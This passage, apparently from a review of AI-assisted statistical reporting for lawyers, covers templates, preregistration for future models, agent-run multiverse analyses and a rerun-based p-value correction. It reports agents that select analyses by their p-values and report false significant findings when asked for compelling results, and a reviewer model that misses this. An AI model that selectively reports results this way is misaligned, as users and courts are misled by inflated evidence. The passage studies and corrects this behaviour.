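Someone would have to write only 30 pieces, from which a program could assemble any of these reports. Of the 30, 22 are sentences, one for each answer to each feature, and eight are passages for the patterns of agreement. Komarla notes that adding logistic regression as a fourth method, with four features of its own, would raise the number of possible reports to 524,288. The number of pieces would rise to 46.

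The number of possible reports is too high. All three methods use the same table, so they share one sample size and one set of data limitations, which leaves seven separate features and only 128 combinations. The pattern of agreement adds no further combinations, because it follows from whether each interval includes 1 and whether the p-value is below 0.05.

Komarla's better argument is that templates rely on rigid cutoffs, which don't separate close results from clear ones. But a program can print the exact p-value and use a separate sentence for borderline results. Using a model doesn't avoid the problem, since several models that McShane and colleagues tested changed their answers between p-values of 0.049 and 0.051.

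Fixed text would prevent some of the errors described earlier. A sentence with blanks for two percentages and their ratio will not present odds as probabilities, and a programmer could define "DSL" once for every report. A wrong definition would appear in every report, but an expert can check 30 passages before anyone uses them.

A model is still useful for whatever the programmer did not anticipate. It can work out which comparison a lawyer's question calls for, answer follow-up questions, and discuss whether an adjustment makes sense given how the data arose. It makes sense for software to write the numbers and standard explanations, and for the model to write the rest. Komarla did not compare the model's reports with fixed templates, so it is unclear how much would be lost by using templates alone.

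### Deciding before seeing the results

Choosing the estimand, the main method and the decision rule in advance prevents a later conflict from influencing the choice. Before running any analysis, the sentencing lawyer could specify the relative risk of a second- or third-strike sentence among people with similar records as the main result, and write down how strong the evidence must be to call a difference a disparity. The report would still include other analyses as secondary results.

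The user should set the decision rule or have someone with no stake in the answer set it. When Alizadeh and colleagues asked Claude Code for supportive results, it still declared support in most of the runs where it wrote its own rule.

A plan can also commit everyone to the wrong analysis. Someone who had planned to compare overall success rates in the kidney stone data would have had to report that keyhole surgery was better. Analysts need to be able to depart from the plan, as long as they report both results and explain the change.

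Researchers often preregister a study, which means publicly recording the plan before they collect the data. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, adapt this to studies in which a language model labels the data. In such a study, a researcher can keep rewording the prompt until the labels support a claim, then preregister the prompt that worked. To prevent this, the protocol uses a model that does not exist yet:

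1. Settle the prompt, the model settings and the analysis using current models.
2. Publicly record them, along with a rule for which future models are eligible.
3. Wait for a company to release the first eligible model.
4. Run the recorded analysis on that model.

The researchers tested the idea on two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, models judged whether AI had written any of 100 peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The researchers counted a false finding when a model labeled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or chose the second day at least 53% of the time. Across 20 models and 11 combinations of prompts and settings, the next model released did not repeat the false finding in 17 of 23 cases (74%) for the reviews and 32 of 44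 (73%) for the diaries. The researchers also preregistered their own experiment six days before xAI released Grok 4.20, which repeated only one of the previous model's seven false findings.

The diary result is less impressive than it looks, because most of the false findings may have been luck that did not repeat. A fair coin lands heads at least 53 times in 100 tosses about 31% of the time, and the next 100 tosses then fall short of 53 about 69% of the time. The protocol is still useful, because a selective researcher would report such lucky results. But we learn less from the experiment about prompts that strongly bias a model, since those prompts may bias the next model too.

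Waiting for a newer model isn't enough, because four of the six models released after the preregistration still gave a false finding with at least one prompt. Thomas and colleagues estimate the median wait at about 10 days.

This experiment did not test the protocol on reconciling statistical results, but a lawyer could use it to commit to a prompt before a new model writes the account. That would prevent the lawyer from generating several drafts and keeping the most favorable one, though an AI agent could still try several analyses within a single run. The new model would also have no track record, so error rates measured on its predecessor might not apply.

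### Running every defensible analysis

A multiverse analysis runs all the defensible specifications and reports the spread of results, so nobody has to pick one in advance. Doing this by hand takes a great deal of expert time. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao divide the work among several AI agents, none of which checks its own output. Their earlier pilot with 150 agents had wasted much of its computation on rediscovering the same choices, so here a single agent lists them:

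1. One agent reproduces the published result from the study's data and code.
2. A second agent lists the analytic choices, such as whom to include and how to define the outcome. It found between 138 and 266 options per study.
3. A third agent rates each option as valid, questionable or invalid. It also chooses the method for calculating p-values before anyone has seen an estimate.
4. A fourth agent writes a program that runs combinations of the valid options for the four to eight most important choices, plus some of the questionable ones.
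5. A fifth agent reviews the program and sends it back if it finds a serious error.
6. Two more agents compare the results with what the original paper says about each choice and write the report.

Gao and Xiao applied this to ten studies from a leading management journal and obtained 1,755 estimates. The cost per study was $28 to $96, with two to five hours of agent time. The original results could all be reproduced, but they varied widely in how well they held up. These are five of them:

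| Study | Estimates in the published direction | In that direction and significant | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 30% | The effect is real in direction but about half the published size |
| C | 95% | 3% | The original test treated units in the same area as independent, although the treatment applied to whole areas |
| E | 22% | 0% | The published effect came from comparisons with units that had already received the treatment |
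| F (main result) | 100% | 67% | The result holds in every specification that uses the authors' preferred form of the treatment variable |
| J | 93% | 47% | Nearly all the significant estimates also show an "effect" before the outcome could have occurred |

Five of the ten papers made an explicit claim about robustness that their own data did not support. One stated that calculating uncertainty at the level of whole areas did not change the results, but when the agents did this, every main estimate was no longer statistically significant.

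Screening the options also requires judgment. In three studies, the screening agent rejected a choice used to produce the original paper's main result. When Gao and Xiao repeated the whole process with a model from another company, the two models reached the same overall verdict on only six of the ten studies and gave the same rating to 66% of the options both had listed. For Study H, the first model chose a test based on redrawing the study's random assignment and found no significant estimates, while the second chose a different test and found 38% significant. For Study I, the second model did not list an adjustment for a trend that the first had included in every estimate, so 46% of the second model's estimates supported the paper, compared with 10% of the first's.

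The percentages are also easy to misread. A result that is significant in 30% of specifications does not have a 30% chance of being true. Each specification counts once, so adding near-copies of one analysis changes the percentage without adding evidence. Counting significant results also reintroduces the 0.05 threshold. In Study G, several reasonable ways of cleaning the data raised the p-value from 0.033 to between 0.051 and 0.098, which counts as a loss of support.

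When methods conflict, the list of choices is more useful than the percentage. For example, the sentencing lawyer would learn that the disparity shrinks after adjusting for prior convictions. The lawyer could then argue about whether to adjust, since that question can't be settled by counting specifications.

Listing the choices in advance can miss some. When Bertran and colleagues sorted the decisions of their agents analyzing soccer data into a fixed set of categories, a third of the 1,120 decisions fit none of them. In *ForkSCOPE*, Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) instead use language models to extract the choices from the code of finished analyses. From 204 AI and 19 human analyses of the red card data, they identified 17 choices that came up in at least a quarter of the analyses and on which those analyses were substantially divided. Among the AI analyses, the choice most strongly associated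 with the verdict was how to calculate the standard errors, which few readers would think to ask about. Human reviewers still judge which options are acceptable. The tool shows them how much each choice matters but hides which answer each option favors, so that they don't choose options by their results.

### Correcting for selective reporting

An agent that tries many analyses and reports the best one gives a p-value that is too small. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) measured this by asking four agents for a "compelling, defensible finding" about a simulated employment program that had no effect. The agents reported a significant effect 54% (Claude Opus 5.5), 74% (Claude Sonnet 5.5), 88% (GPT-6.1 Sol) and 98% (GPT-6 Luna) of the time. A test chosen in advance would have found one about 5% of the time.

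The researchers correct the p-value by using something that is impossible with human analysts, which is to erase the agent's memory and run it again. The procedure is:

1. The agent analyzes the data, reports a p-value and saves its code.
2. A program draws many random subsamples of the data and runs the saved code on each. It sorts them into favorable subsamples, where the p-value is at least as small as the original, and unfavorable ones.
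3. Fresh copies of the agent analyze subsamples of both kinds from the beginning, with the original prompt.
4. The researchers count how often the copies choose the original analysis again.

If the agent chooses the same analysis equally often in both groups, the results did not influence its choice and the p-value needs no correction. Otherwise, with a as the share of favorable subsamples on which it repeats the choice and b as the share of unfavorable ones:

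corrected p = (p × a) / [p × a + (1 − p) × b]

Gunsilius and colleagues tried this on data from a well-known study of fast-food restaurants before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage. They asked GPT-6 Luna for the most statistically compelling finding, and it reported that the increase had raised employment, with a p-value of 0.0252. Its copies repeated the analysis on 12.6% of the favorable subsamples and 7.2% of the unfavorable ones:

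(0.0252 × 0.126) / (0.0252 × 0.126 + 0.9748 × 0.072) = 0.043

The corrected value is itself uncertain because it depends on a limited number of reruns. Its upper limit was 0.052, so the finding no longer passed the researchers' test at the 0.05 level.

In experiments with known answers, the correction removed most of the false findings but also some of the true ones:

| Data given to GPT-6 Luna | Significant before correction | Significant after correction |
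|---|---|---|
| Simulated program with no effect | 98% | 5% |
| Data from three real studies, with a made-up or shuffled treatment | 97% | 6% |
| Simulated program that raises employment by 6.2 percentage points | 100% | 50% |
| Simulated program that raises employment by 9.6 percentage points | 100% | 88% |

If the test of employment had been chosen in advance, it would have detected the smaller effect 79% of the time and the larger one 99% of the time. So when the user knows what to test, planning the analysis is better than correcting the p-value afterward.

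How much an agent selects depends on the model and the task. In the minimum wage experiment, the p-values from Luna's copies bunched just below 0.05. The copies were between 2 and 12.6 times as likely to choose a given way of measuring employment, or of handling differences between restaurant chains, when that choice gave the most significant result. Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed almost no selection on the same data. It refused to lead with the smallest p-value, explaining that it had looked at about 30 results. But it reported false findings in 74% of the simulations.

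Older findings may not apply to newer models. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated Miao and colleagues' immigration experiment and again found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to reach the conclusion that matched its assigned belief, but Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna did not. However, when the researchers asked Luna to find a compelling result for a think tank's policy brief, it was still 2.4 times as likely to report its chosen analysis when the result looked favorable as when it did not.

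Agents sometimes try to correct their p-values by counting the tests they ran, but this doesn't work well because the number of tests depends on what the agent saw along the way. On the minimum wage data, GPT-6.1 Sol counted 26 tests and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70, whereas the rerun method gave 0.053. On subsamples of the same data, its count ranged from 6 to 194. In the simulations, the four agents' reports seldom gave the corrected figure at the start, where a busy reader would look.

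The rerun method has several limits:

- It needs many reruns. The minimum wage example took 3,000.
- It needs a fairly large dataset. The simulations used a tenth of the data for each rerun, which would be about nine defendants from the *Windom* table.
- It can fail when the agent rarely repeats itself. In 19 of 99 simulations without an effect, no copy chose the original analysis.
- It corrects for the agent's choices but not the user's, such as rewording the prompt after seeing a disappointing result.

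The most important limit for reconciliation is that correcting a p-value does not ensure that the analysis answers the right question. If an agent reported only the combined kidney stone results, a doctor would be misled about which operation works better, even if the method corrected the p-value perfectly.

### Expert review

Komarla writes that a lawyer must review each report before submitting it to a court, but leaves the question of how lawyers would find the errors to future work. Lawyers may miss them, as in the *Windom* case, where a judge, lawyers on both sides and an expert witness all worked with a misread odds ratio. In Miao and colleagues' study, human reviewers also approved most of the reports they saw, even though the agents' beliefs had influenced the results.

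Software reviewers are good at finding some kinds of error. In Gao and Xiao's ten studies, the code review agent found five serious errors, including a test for false effects that the real effect had contaminated. It found them before the human reviewers looked at the files, so we don't know whether people would have noticed them. But reviewing one report at a time cannot reveal selective reporting. GPT-6.1 Sol judged 98.5% of Luna's minimum wage analyses to be methodologically sound, although their p-values bunched just below 0.05.

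Reviewers also need more than the written report. Balaji and colleagues could recover only about 64% of the decisions in the AI analysts' code from the reports, and 53% for the human analysts. What a reviewer needs depends on the error:

| Possible error | What the reviewer needs to see |
|---|---|
| Odds described as probabilities, or groups reversed | The four counts and the two rates |
| A lenient outcome described as a harsh one | A definition of the outcome and its alternatives |
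| Two tests that disagree for a technical reason | The exact version of each test, including any continuity correction |
| The wrong adjustment | The results with and without it, and an account of how the data arose |
| Selective reporting | The prompt, the code and a log of every analysis the agent ran |

A lawyer can check the first two rows without statistical training. In *Windom*, anyone who calculated the two rates from the counts would have seen that Black defendants were not 44% more likely to face the more serious charge. A lawyer is also more likely than a statistician to know that an ordinary fixed term is usually milder than a second-strike sentence. A statistician is needed for the last three rows, although a lawyer who knows the local courts may have to explain how the data arose.

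A law office could test its reviewers by planting known errors in some practice reports and counting how many they catch. It could also give only half the reviewers the counts, definitions and log along with the report, to see whether the extra material is worth their time.
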